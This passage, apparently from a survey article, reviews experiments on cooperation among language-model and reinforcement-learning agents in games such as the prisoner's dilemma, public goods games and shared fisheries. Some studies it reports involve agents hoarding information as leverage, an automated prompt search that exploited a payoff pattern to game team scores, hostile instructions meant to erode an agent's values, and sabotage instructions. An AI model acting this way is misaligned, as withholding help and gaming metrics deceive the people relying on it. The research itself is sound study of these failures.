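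The researchers then added a reminder, with no rule change or moral appeal, that maximizing the payoff in one round might not give the highest total. The gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation rates with generous and exploitative partners grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. The model could evidently take the long run into account but didn't do so reliably without the reminder. Similarly, Llama-3-70B could calculate a safe catch but didn't use it when fishing. However, Jung and colleagues tried the reminder on only one reasoning model, and it had little effect on the non-reasoning model Llama-3.1-8B.

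The reminder also didn't turn Qwen3-8B into a perfect score maximizer. The exploitative partners never cooperated after a defection, so constant defection against them earned about 1 point a round. Always cooperating would have earned about 1.9 or 2.5, despite the exploitation, but the model's cooperation with these partners still collapsed. It behaved more like someone who rewards kindness and refuses to be exploited than someone who only wants the most points.

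Cooperation can fall even when agents are told to consider the long run. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, told seven open models to aim for long-term rewards in games with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. Showing them more of the game's history reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two past rounds, but 21% when it could see 80.

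Removing the written chain of thought often made this decline smaller. That counts against a simple version of the payoff explanation, because steady cooperation raises agents' payoffs in these games and reasoning should have helped them see it. Liu and colleagues found that as the visible history grew, agents wrote less about the future in their reasoning, relative to past events and risks. To test whether this mattered, they trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a public goods game. With 80 rounds of history visible, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across four games, three of which were not in the training examples.

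The researchers selected those examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate as well as to look ahead. Still, the experiment suggests that the content of reasoning matters as well as the amount, because long discussions of old betrayals and of future gains can push a model in opposite directions.

### Small effects in newer comparisons

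The best way to isolate the effect of reasoning is to switch it on and off in one model, and recent experiments that do this show much smaller effects than the early comparisons. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in ten cooperation games, including prisoner's dilemmas, public goods games and a commons dilemma. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3 (36.6% versus 31.0%), the reverse of the order Li and Shirado found.

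Differences between developers were far larger. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano only 1.5%, and Affonso found that the developer predicted cooperation better than reasoning ability did. Those two scores are not fully comparable because the largest models, including Opus, played only against fixed strategies, while the smaller ones, including Nano, also played one another. Affonso also lists GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini as models without thinking, but OpenAI released both as reasoning models, so their very low scores could partly reflect reasoning. Neither problem affects the two comparisons of a model with thinking on and off.

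Affonso's last-round results also show how much the setup can matter. Gemini 3 Pro started at 87% cooperation and fell to zero in round ten, whereas de Melo and colleagues found that Gemini 3 would cooperate to the end with a generous partner of good reputation. Affonso's prompts gave no information about reputation. A model's cooperation rate in one game therefore does not reliably predict what it will do in another.

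A model's beliefs about its partner can also change which choice is better for it. If two players are certain to make the same decision, even a selfish player does better by cooperating, because the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave nine models a score for how similar their partner was to them. Six went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. Higher reasoning effort brought the models' behavior closer to the formal theory's predictions. But cooperation based on similarity became very difficult with more than two players, so similarity may not help a homogeneous group of five fishers much.

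### Textbooks, contests and training rewards

A reasoning model may free-ride because it recognizes the game and recalls the textbook answer, which is that self-interested players contribute nothing in a single-round public goods game (the Nash equilibrium). Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used a classifier and found this kind of argument in 36% of o1-mini's contribution decisions, compared with 4% for the cooperative models.

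In the dictator game, o1 gave away 42 points on average, although each point it gave brought its partner only one. It rarely contributed in the public goods game, where giving up 50 points would have brought the others 150. An agent with a fixed concern for others' payoffs should be more willing to contribute to the public good than to give in the dictator game. Perhaps o1 treated the dictator game as a question about fairness and the public goods game as a problem with a known solution. But a player who dislikes unequal outcomes and expects everyone else to free-ride could also make both choices.

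If recall is responsible, disguising the game should weaken the effect. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described their game as a community project, o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69% to 46%, while Llama's hardly changed. This was a single run, and the rules still stated the payoffs. With a multiplier of 2.5 instead of 1.6, a player loses less by contributing and helps others more, yet o1-mini's average contribution fell from 5.4 tokens to 1.4. This looks more like following a fixed rule than weighing gains and losses, though it was also a single run.

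Textbook knowledge can also favor cooperation. In the explanations that de Melo and colleagues collected, all three newer models mentioned tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move. Recalling textbook knowledge might therefore explain both free-riding in one round and cooperation over twenty rounds, which would make it hard to distinguish from understanding the payoffs.

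Li and Shirado suggest a different cause, that reasoning models treat the task as a contest in which one player's gain is another's loss. They note that some of the techniques behind these models came from work on poker. Their own punishment experiment gives little support for this explanation in o1's case. The model could give up 6 points to remove 30 from a partner who had failed to share. A player trying to finish ahead should usually do this, but o1 did so in only 4 of 100 trials, compared with 13 for GPT-4o. In the harmony game, too, the newer models cooperated however their partners behaved. These models seem to act more to raise their own scores than to beat other players.

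Training rewards might explain that interest, since developers often train reasoning models by rewarding each one for solving a problem by itself. A model trained this way could learn to maximize any score it sees, even when the prompt gives it no goal. But cooperation didn't fall at every developer as this training spread, which suggests that the training doesn't always have this effect. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. Training can clearly change how much a model cooperates, but we can't tell from these results which part of the training is responsible. To find out, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with different rewards.

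### When the goal is cooperative

Most of these prompts either gave the model no goal or told it to pursue its own score, so the experiments provide little evidence about how reasoning affects an agent instructed to care about others. Jung and colleagues came closest to testing this. They put five agents running on the same model in a group and had each pair play ten rounds at a time. Some of the agents had a "Resilient Cooperator" persona, with instructions to cooperate by default, respond mildly to defection, forgive quickly and avoid exploiting the final rounds.

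When two of the five agents had this persona, the other three cooperated about 9 percentage points more than agents in groups without the persona if the group used a reasoning model, and about 10 points less if it used an ordinary model. The reasoning models seem to have responded to reliable partners by cooperating more, though the gain was close to zero for one of the three reasoning models.

For all five models, agents with the persona also cooperated less in mixed groups than in groups where every agent had it, by about 4 to 24 points. Some decline is consistent with the instructions, which allow brief retaliation. But the instructions also supply most of the strategy, so an agent can follow them without working out what would be good for the group.

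A model instructed to maximize everyone's combined payoff would have to work out how much to contribute. If the payoff explanation is right, more reasoning should make an agent with that goal contribute more in a single-round public goods game.

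## Tests that separate unwillingness from inability

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave agents a group goal of this kind and removed the dilemma. Every agent was told to cooperate and to maximize the whole system's revenue, and agents lost nothing by helping each other. Any weight *w* above zero therefore makes helping the better choice. A selfish agent gains nothing directly by refusing, though it might withhold information to trade for something it needs.

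### A game in which helping is free

Ten agents, all running on the same model, work at a fictional company for twenty rounds. There are 100 pieces of business information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with its own set. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces. An agent that holds all four can submit the task, which earns $10,000, and then gets a new task. An agent that sends a piece keeps a copy, and a public directory shows who holds what.

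The agents move one at a time, in a random order each round. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit tasks as often as it likes. It can also send a false value, which halves the revenue from any task the recipient completes with it but costs the sender nothing.

Perfect play is simple. An agent asks every holder for each piece it needs, sends whatever others request, and submits each task as soon as it can. Pieces requested in one round allow a submission in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can complete 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in total. A program following these rules averaged 204 because copies of the pieces spread, so agents increasingly already had what they needed. Yadav and colleagues used that average as the ceiling.

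Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 78.9% of that ceiling and o3-mini reached 50.4%, but o3 reached only 16.9%, even though it is more capable than o3-mini. A strong model can therefore do very badly at an easy cooperative task. Across eight models, scores had almost no correlation with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers (*r* = 0.16, *p* = 0.71). Capability may still matter, because with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

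### Automating one side of the exchange

A group can score poorly because its agents don't share, don't ask or don't submit. To find out which, the researchers ran two more versions of the game. In one, meant to isolate willingness, the program requested every missing piece on each agent's behalf, and the agents decided whether to send what others needed. In the other, meant to isolate skill, the program truthfully answered every request, and the agents decided what to ask for and when to submit. A group could do well in this second version even if none of its members wanted to share.

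All figures below are percentages of the ceiling.

| Model | Ordinary game | Program makes the requests | Program answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
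| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest case of a competence failure. Its agents shared readily when the program made the requests, but they did badly when they had to make the requests themselves, even though every request was guaranteed an answer. o3 showed the reverse pattern, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that the failures of o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini are mainly cooperation failures. GPT-4.1-mini did poorly in both versions, and DeepSeek-R1 fell well short of the ceiling in both.

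### Did automated requests isolate willingness?

The o3-mini result is hard to explain as unwillingness. In the ordinary game, the o3-mini agents answered 94.6% of requests. When the program made the requests for them, the agents had one less task, but the group's output fell by two thirds. It's not obvious why a model that shares readily would stop because a program wrote the request.

The study's appendix helps separate unwillingness from inability. It lists the share of requests that agents answered and, of the tasks for which they already held all four pieces, the share they submitted.

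| Model | Requests answered: ordinary game | Requests answered: automated requests | Finishable tasks submitted: ordinary game | Finishable tasks submitted: automated requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 94.6% | 76.5% | 95.4% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.4% | 65.0% | 95.1% | 70.5% |
| o3 | 60.1% | 61.7% | 44.6% | 42.6% |

The agents still had to submit their own tasks in this version, so the score measures more than willingness. With automated requests, o3-mini agents left almost 40% of their finishable tasks unsubmitted. Submitting a task benefits both the agent and the group, so selfishness can't explain the unsubmitted tasks. GPT-5-mini agents answered a larger share of requests than before but completed half as many tasks.

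Modest lapses also add up quickly in this game. If an agent needs four pieces and each request succeeds 76.5% of the time, all four arrive only about a third of the time. Submitting 60.7% of those tasks would leave the group at about 21% of the ceiling, not far from o3-mini's actual 17.2%. (This is only a rough guide, because the program repeats requests each round.)

Overload is a plausible cause, since agents facing a long list of requests may miss some of them and forget their own tasks. The published averages imply that o3-mini groups exchanged about 820 messages per run with automated requests, compared with 450 in the ordinary game. But GPT-5-mini's total hardly changed, so the number of messages can't be the whole explanation.

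The appendix's submission rates for a test with twenty agents appear to measure total output, since each equals the number of completed tasks divided by 400. The much lower rates for nearly every model may therefore not offer further support. When the group doubled to twenty, o3-mini's output as a share of the ceiling fell only from 50% to 47%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 46% to 20%.

Requests can also go unanswered without being refused. The appendix reports a response rate of 74% for GPT-5-mini even when the program answered every request, perhaps because the game ignores duplicate pieces. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 52% to 96% when the program wrote the requests, so its agents may have been missing one another's messages in the ordinary game.

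A cleaner test of willingness would automate submissions as well as requests. Without that test, the evidence for a cooperation failure is weak for o3-mini and mixed for GPT-5-mini. It is stronger for o3, which did about equally badly whether or not the program made the requests. But o3 submitted every task that could be finished when the program handled the replies, and fewer than half of them when its agents dealt with one another. Automating the replies removed a distraction as well as the need for willing partners.

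### What the agents wrote about sharing

Each agent also had to write "private thoughts" explaining its strategy for the turn. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's.

The figure for o3-mini was 0.1%, which is further reason to doubt that its agents were deliberately uncooperative. The analyzed runs differ from the main results: o3-mini completed only 27 tasks per run, compared with 103 in the ordinary game. But this poor performance makes the near absence of such language more striking.

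The researchers acknowledge that a model may write reasons that justify a choice but did not cause it. The models also had to include these reasons in their answers, so what they wrote may differ from the longer reasoning that a model such as o3 does before answering.

Some of o3's apparent unwillingness may have been confusion. One o3 agent planned to "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need," which would make sense if sending a piece meant losing it. Senders keep a copy, but the printed prompt doesn't mention this and says that sending will "transfer" information. An agent could still have noticed the copy in its own list afterward. Another o3 agent called a piece with a value of 100 "a great bargaining chip," but the value has no effect on what a task pays.

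Yadav and colleagues say that o3 and GPT-5-mini began using the language of trade without any financial framing. But the prompt included a board listing each agent's revenue in dollars, which could easily suggest a competition.

### Three remedies

The researchers then tried three changes to the ordinary game. They gave agents an explicit protocol for requesting what they needed, sending what others requested and submitting tasks immediately, which should help agents that lack skill. They paid a bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of what a task pays, which should help agents that see no reason to share. They also hid the revenue board, which should help agents that treat the game as a contest.

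| Model | Explicit protocol | Sharing bonus | Hidden rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78% | +47% | +26% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64% | +20% | +114% |
| o3-mini | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +21% | +10% | +4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6% | −5% | −15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2% | +1% | +1% |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, which is consistent with its agents needing a reason to share, but much of the gain came from better execution. The share of finishable tasks they submitted rose from 45% to 77%, while the share of requests they answered rose only from 60% to 69%. For o3-mini, the bonus was the least effective of the three changes, which also doesn't fit the diagnosis of unwillingness.

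The protocol's results are harder to interpret because its second step tells agents to send information, which could help an unwilling agent as much as an unskilled one. GPT-5-mini doubled its output with the protocol, although the earlier test had classed it as unwilling and highly skilled. The best score under any remedy was DeepSeek-R1's 166 tasks with the protocol, still well below 204.

Hiding the rankings also removed public system messages and the agents' records of their own past thoughts. GPT-4.1-mini gained the most, with its output rising from 12 tasks to 25, but its thoughts had contained almost no mention of withholding or leverage, so a shorter prompt may have helped it more than reduced rivalry did. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) tested ten frontier models in simulated trading, bargaining and auctions, and likewise found that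 the effects of giving agents more detailed information depended heavily on the model.

### Understanding the cost of helping

Economists face the opposite problem with people, who may look generous because they misunderstand a game. They commonly check for this by having someone play a public goods game with computerized partners, so contributing can't benefit another person. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* used this method and concluded that apparent altruism came mostly from confused, self-interested players.

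Researchers can also quiz the players, but the results depend on which question they ask. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, discuss an experiment that reported confusion in only 2.5% to 4% of players. In one of the experiment's two studies, 74% of players failed a different question about the same payoffs, even after passing an initial quiz. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that the experiment had no comparison group with fewer practice questions.

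Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measured understanding and willingness separately in newer models. An agent could earn 0.35 points by working on its own question, or pay a cost *k* to discover which of its partner's options was unsafe. In one experiment, a scripted partner always used the information correctly, which earned the team 1 point. The helper received a share *α* of that point, so helping paid off for the helper only if

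*α* > 0.35 + *k*.

Four frontier models identified the more profitable choice every time. Anthropic's Fable 5 still helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping lowered its own payoff, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when the payoff was just below the break-even point and always helped when it was just above. All three understood the payoffs, so the difference in how often they helped must come from something else, such as concern for the partner or how strictly each model pursued its assigned payoff.

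The ranking reversed when two agents running on the same model played the full game without scripts. At a cost of 0.10, Fable 5 bought information for its partner in only 26.7% of opportunities, and its teams never succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol bought it every time, and its teams always succeeded. Even a selfish agent can prefer that outcome, because each agent earns 0.55 if both help successfully and 0.35 if both work alone. (About half of Fable 5's responses were in an invalid format, which accounts for some of its trouble.)

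Malenfant also tracked whether agents passed on what they learned. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, bought information in 77.8% of opportunities but transferred it successfully in only 9.2%, so a test that counted only purchases would make it look very helpful.

Team success can be misleading too. When an automatic search rewrote the prompts for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to raise its score, team success rose from 22% to 100% while purchases fell from 51% to almost zero. The new prompts exploited the fact that the option with the highest listed payoff was always unsafe. When Malenfant removed this pattern, team success fell to 12.5%.

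### When willing agents can't combine what they know

Another approach is to remove any incentive to hold back. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave two copies of a model different halves of the information needed to solve a puzzle and scored only their joint answer. They compared each pair with a single agent that received both halves in the same incomplete form as the pair did. If that agent succeeded and the pair failed, the difficulty lay in working together rather than solving the puzzle.

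On mazes and other spatial puzzles, one agent with the complete information scored 0.748 on average, one agent with both halves scored 0.699, and a pair scored 0.426. Across three types of puzzle, the need to work with another agent accounted for 80% to 86% of the total loss. In one maze, two DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents agreed on the first step and then ended the conversation.

Pairs that failed often invented facts, didn't ask for missing ones, didn't combine their information, or accepted an answer without checking it. Instructions aimed at these four mistakes recovered about 38% of the loss. Sun and colleagues found that more capable models lost less, whereas Yadav and colleagues found no link between capability and group performance. The results may differ because the puzzles Sun and colleagues used had no individual earnings to compete over.

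*Collab-Overcooked* (2025) separately scores how well agents in a cooking game ask for help and how well they respond to requests. In one example, an agent can't reach the ingredients, so it correctly asks its partner to fetch a bell pepper, and the partner does. The separate scores can show which side of an exchange failed without automating the other side, but a failed response could still come from either unwillingness or confusion.

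Agents can also share information and then use it badly. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) compared teams that knew which member was the expert with teams that didn't, and with the expert working alone. Telling a team who the expert was helped only modestly. The team still did worse than the expert, mainly because members compromised between expert and non-expert opinions instead of deferring to the expert. Compromising also limited the harm from sabotage, so teams did almost as well when one member had instructions to sabotage them.

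## Agents trained to be prosocial

Researchers can reward an agent during training for acting as if it cares about its group, instead of telling it to care. They first tried this on small neural networks that learned simple video games from scratch. Those agents were not trained on human text, so any cooperation between them came from the game and the reward.

### Guilt, envy and apples

In the game Harvest, five agents move around a grid and earn one point for each apple they collect. Apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, and an area the agents strip bare never recovers. In Cleanup, apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough, and an agent has to leave the orchard to clean it. Harvest is a common-pool resource problem, while Cleanup is closer to a public goods game in which players contribute labor. In both games, an agent can also give up one point to take 50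 away from another agent.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, found that selfish learners failed in both games. They then borrowed a formula that economists use for people who dislike unequal outcomes. If agent *i* earns *r*ᵢ in a group of *N*, its shaped reward is

*r*ᵢ − (α/(*N* − 1)) Σⱼ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − (β/(*N* − 1)) Σⱼ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0)

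where both sums run over the other agents. The α term is a crude model of envy, because it penalizes an agent for earning less than others. The β term penalizes it for earning more, which is a crude model of guilt. Agents collect apples at different moments, so the program compares running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

In Cleanup, guilt worked well, and two of the five agents did most of the cleaning. Envy didn't help. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little. Envy helped much more, even when only one of the five agents had it, because that agent fined the others for taking too much.

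Fining a neighbor can raise an envious agent's shaped reward. Suppose an agent with α = 5, the value that worked best, has 5 points and its four neighbors have 10 each. Its shaped reward is its 5 points minus an envy penalty of 25, or −20. If it spends a point to fine one neighbor 50 points, it has only 4 points left, but its shaped reward rises to −18.5 because only three neighbors are still ahead of it.

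The reward that best protected the shared apples was not a kind one, and the groups lost many points to fines. Guilty agents avoided those losses but were easy to exploit, and groups did well in Cleanup only when most members had the same trait.

Some of the benefit also had little to do with values. The guilt or envy penalty stopped helping when Hughes and colleagues delayed it. They argue that the penalty gives an agent an early signal of harm that would otherwise appear much too late for it to learn the connection. A shaped reward can therefore make an agent seem more concerned for others when it has only helped the agent learn the delayed effects of its actions.

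### Altruists who need someone to be selfish

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, built their reward from social value orientation, the psychological measure described earlier. They first calculate an angle for what actually happened,

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

and then give the agent

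*r*ᵢ − *w*′ × |target angle − θ|

where *w*′ sets how much the angle matters. A target of 0° means wanting everything for oneself, 45° means wanting the same as the others get on average, and 90° means wanting the others to have everything.

The agents were trained in populations of 30 and played in randomly chosen groups of five. In some populations, all agents shared one target, while in others the targets varied around an average. Equality scores range from 0 to 1, as in GovSim.

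| Population | Harvest: group reward | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: group reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The 45° agents did barely better than the selfish ones, although they look like the fairest of the group. They learned to be equal, but the formula for their extra reward gave them no reason to collect more apples. Five agents with one apple each hit the 45° target exactly, and so do five agents with 300 each.

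The pure altruists collected far more apples, but a few agents ended up with most of them. McKee and colleagues found that most of these agents supported the group while a small number specialized in collecting the apples. Even when every agent is trained to favor the others, some of them still have to do the collecting.

The paper credits diversity for the better results of mixed populations. This is uncertain because the experiments included no population with every agent at 75°, so the lower average target could account for some of the difference. At 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, mixed populations earned 764 in Harvest and 6 in Cleanup, not much more than uniform ones.

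Agents with higher targets learned some useful habits in training. In Harvest, they were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch, and they kept farther away from other agents, which prevented groups from stripping a single patch. In Cleanup, they went to clean the river while there were still apples to pick.

A later method rewards both altruism and fairness. The paper appeared online in July 2026, although its own reference line dates it to a 2022 conference. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, give an agent who expects a future reward of *X*, while its partner expects *Y*, a score of

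(*aX*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*Y*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

for positive rewards. Here *a* is the weight on the agent's own reward, and lowering ρ makes inequality more costly. They set *a* at 0.3. With ρ = 1, the score is a plain weighted average, so giving a partner all of 10 apples scores 7 and splitting them scores 5. With ρ = 0.2, the setting for Cleanup, an even split still scores 5 but giving everything away scores only about 1.7. That removes the altruists' problem of needing someone else to be selfish.

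In a hard version of Cleanup with two agents, both agents trained with the new method did a substantial amount of cleaning in nine of ten runs. Both did so in two runs with Hughes and colleagues' reward, and in none when each agent learned from the pair's average reward. Agents trained with the new method also collected the most apples in Harvest, though each method had a single training run. Nearly all of this evidence comes from pairs. When Wei and colleagues tried groups of five in Harvest, moderate changes to the fairness setting made no significant difference.

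### How selfish can an agent remain?

Developers might prefer agents that still look after their own tasks, which raises the question of how much concern for others is enough. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measure this by having agents swap rewards. Each agent keeps a share *s* of what it earns and splits the rest equally among the other *n* − 1, so it receives

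*sR*ᵢ + ((1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1)) Σⱼ *R*ⱼ

with the sum again over the others. The self-interest level is the largest *s* at which cooperating is still every agent's better choice. A high level means that a mild concern for others is enough.

This is the altruism weight in another form, since *w* = (1 − *s*)/((*n* − 1)*s*). In a one-round public goods game, full cooperation requires *s* below *m*/*n*. In the earlier game with four players and a multiplier of 2, an agent can keep up to half its reward, which again gives a weight of 1/3.

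There is no such formula for a game like Harvest, so Willis and colleagues trained seven agents to be selfish and then lowered *s* in steps until the group recovered. In their version of Harvest, the average group reward rose from 295 to 540 when *s* fell from 0.33 to 0.29. They put the self-interest level between those two values of *s* for Harvest, and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Cleanup. These ranges correspond to a *w* of roughly 0.33 to 0.4 for Harvest and 0.4 to 0.5 for Cleanup. The value for the simple GovSim fishery, 0.375, falls within the Harvest range.

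These estimates are deliberately demanding. Agents that had not first learned selfish habits could cooperate at a slightly higher *s*.

Two other results from the same study also show competence failures. In Harvest, seven agents with fully shared rewards together collected less than one agent did alone. In a third game, agents could eat mushrooms that rewarded only the eater or mushrooms that rewarded everyone. Most learned to eat the first kind, although even a selfish agent would have earned more in the long run from the second, because eating a mushroom made more of the same kind grow. The agents discovered this only when the researchers added players gradually during training.

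### Moral rewards for language models

Language models already have behavioral tendencies from earlier training, which a shaped reward then modifies. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned a model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earned 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 4 and the cooperator earned nothing.

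Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, summarizes the method as

reward = game points + α × moral score of the action

where α now sets the weight of the moral score. Tennant and colleagues drew their moral rewards from utilitarianism and from deontology, which judges whether an act follows a moral rule.

The choice of reward affects how easily others can exploit the agent. If the reward is the sum of both players' points, cooperating raises it from 4 to 6 when the partner cooperates and from 2 to 4 when the partner defects. An agent that fully learns to maximize this reward will keep cooperating with a partner who always defects, earning nothing while the partner earns 4 points a round. A reward based on a rule can avoid this problem. For example, a penalty for defecting against someone who has just cooperated leaves the agent free to defect against a defector.

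Tennant and colleagues report that moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to several other matrix games, in which a small table lists every payoff. *MoralReason* (2025) criticizes this evidence because the test games resemble the training game and the training was long. The objection seems fair, since a model trained to choose the cooperative option in a two-by-two table can do well on similar tables without becoming prosocial in general. In a simulated fishery, an agent has to work out how much to catch instead of picking a cooperative option.

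Singh trained three open models on the prisoner's dilemma, then tested them further from the training game, on 30 short stories with a moral choice, such as whether to sell medicine to a poor family. Some prompts included hostile instructions meant to talk the agent out of its values. A score from 0 to 1 measured how unethical the choices were.

Hostile instructions raised the untrained Gemma-2-27B model's score by an average of 0.162. After training with a moral reward like the one Tennant and colleagues used, the increase was only 0.032. Training on the game points alone left it at 0.153, so the benefit came from the moral part of the reward rather than practice at the game. The effect was in the same direction for two smaller models, though the result for the smallest was inconclusive. One kind of hostile instruction still worked fairly well on the trained 27B model.

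The same training cut that model's accuracy on a separate set of ethics questions from 78% to 66.5%. Singh checked that the model was giving different answers and not just badly formatted ones. Training can apparently make an agent harder to corrupt while making it worse at judging right from wrong.

### Teaching a model to universalize

Researchers can also skip the trial and error by working out what an agent with certain preferences would do and training the model on those answers. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, did this with GPT-4o. One version learned the choices of *homo economicus*, who cares only about its own payoff. Another learned those of *homo moralis*, whose preferences include a form of universalization. Leaving out any dislike of inequality, *homo moralis* maximizes

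(1 − κ) × (own payoff, given what it expects the other player to do) + κ × (own payoff if the other player used the same strategy)

with κ between 0 and 1.

To extend the formula to a group playing a single-round public goods game, we ask what would happen if everyone contributed. With four players and a multiplier of 2, an agent that contributes a coin loses half a coin if nobody else changes their contribution and gains a whole coin if everybody contributes one too. The agent therefore contributes if κ is above 1/3, which is also the threshold for an altruist's *w*. The two kinds of agent differ at the lake, where an altruist's best catch depends on how much it expects the others to catch, while an agent with κ = 1 takes 10 tons from a full lake whatever it expects.

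Before any training, GPT-4o was generous but showed little tendency to universalize. When it moved first in a prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people, and changing the payoffs made little difference. Lu and colleagues estimated its κ at 0.05, half the human figure. A strong dislike of earning more than the other player fitted its choices much better, but the researchers caution that this only summarizes its behavior and may just reflect a fixed habit of cooperating.

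After fine-tuning on a small set of solved games, the moral and selfish versions behaved more consistently with their assigned preferences. Lu and colleagues then had them set prices in a simulated market with two sellers. When the prompt encouraged the sellers to keep prices high, the moral version charged less than the selfish version, and the original GPT-4o charged the most, close to what a monopolist would. When the prompt stressed competition, the moral version priced well below the normal competitive level.

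Under the formula, universalizing between the two sellers should raise prices, not lower them, because each seller's own profit is highest when both charge the same high price. Perhaps the model counted customers among the people affected, or perhaps it learned a looser idea of being moral from its training examples. Either way, the training influenced its behavior in the new game, but the preference that carried over wasn't quite the one the researchers wrote down.

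### What a model reads about people

Training can change a model's expectations about others without rewarding it for cooperating. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, on thousands of invented news articles, research papers, forum threads and similar documents about how people use AI assistants. Each set of documents covered the same 1,625 situations but gave the users a different main motive. For example, a researcher who asks for a literature review wants to make findings accessible to the public in the prosocial set, but wants to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders in the antisocial set. A third set described people pursuing legitimate goals of their own, and a fourth described people just getting a task done.

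The documents described users, not fishers, and contained no instructions for the model. The researchers trained three copies each of the prosocial and antisocial versions and ran five simulations with each copy in GovSim's fishery. Every agent still had a prompt instructing it to maximize its own long-term income. The reference agents used the original Qwen3-32B.

| Group of five | Lasted to month twelve | Average survival time | Average catch per fisher |
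|---|---|---|---|
| All reference agents | 5 of 5 runs | 12.0 months | 113 tons |
| All prosocial | 6 of 15 runs | 9.3 months | 82 tons |
| All antisocial | 0 of 15 runs | 1.1 months | 20 tons |
| Four reference, one prosocial | 14 of 15 runs | 11.7 months | 109 tons |
| Four reference, one antisocial | 0 of 15 runs | 3.7 months | 34 tons |

The prosocial groups, whose agents were trained on text saying that people are kind, did much better than the antisocial groups but worse than the model without such training. One of their six successful runs ended with an empty lake, because a run counts as a success if there are enough fish at the start of month twelve.

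One likely reason is that the fine-tuning damaged the models. The trained models sometimes wrote something like an article when the program needed a catch size. In one run with a related antisocial model, the program read an agent's request as 2,024 tons, presumably because the agent had written a year. The researchers gave every model, including the reference model, a short course of reinforcement learning on correct formatting, which reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. The prosocial groups also negotiated less (36% of their usable remarks, compared with 79% for the reference groups). Kumar and colleagues report no fishery runs with the two neutral document sets, which would have shown how much harm fine-tuning does regardless of content.

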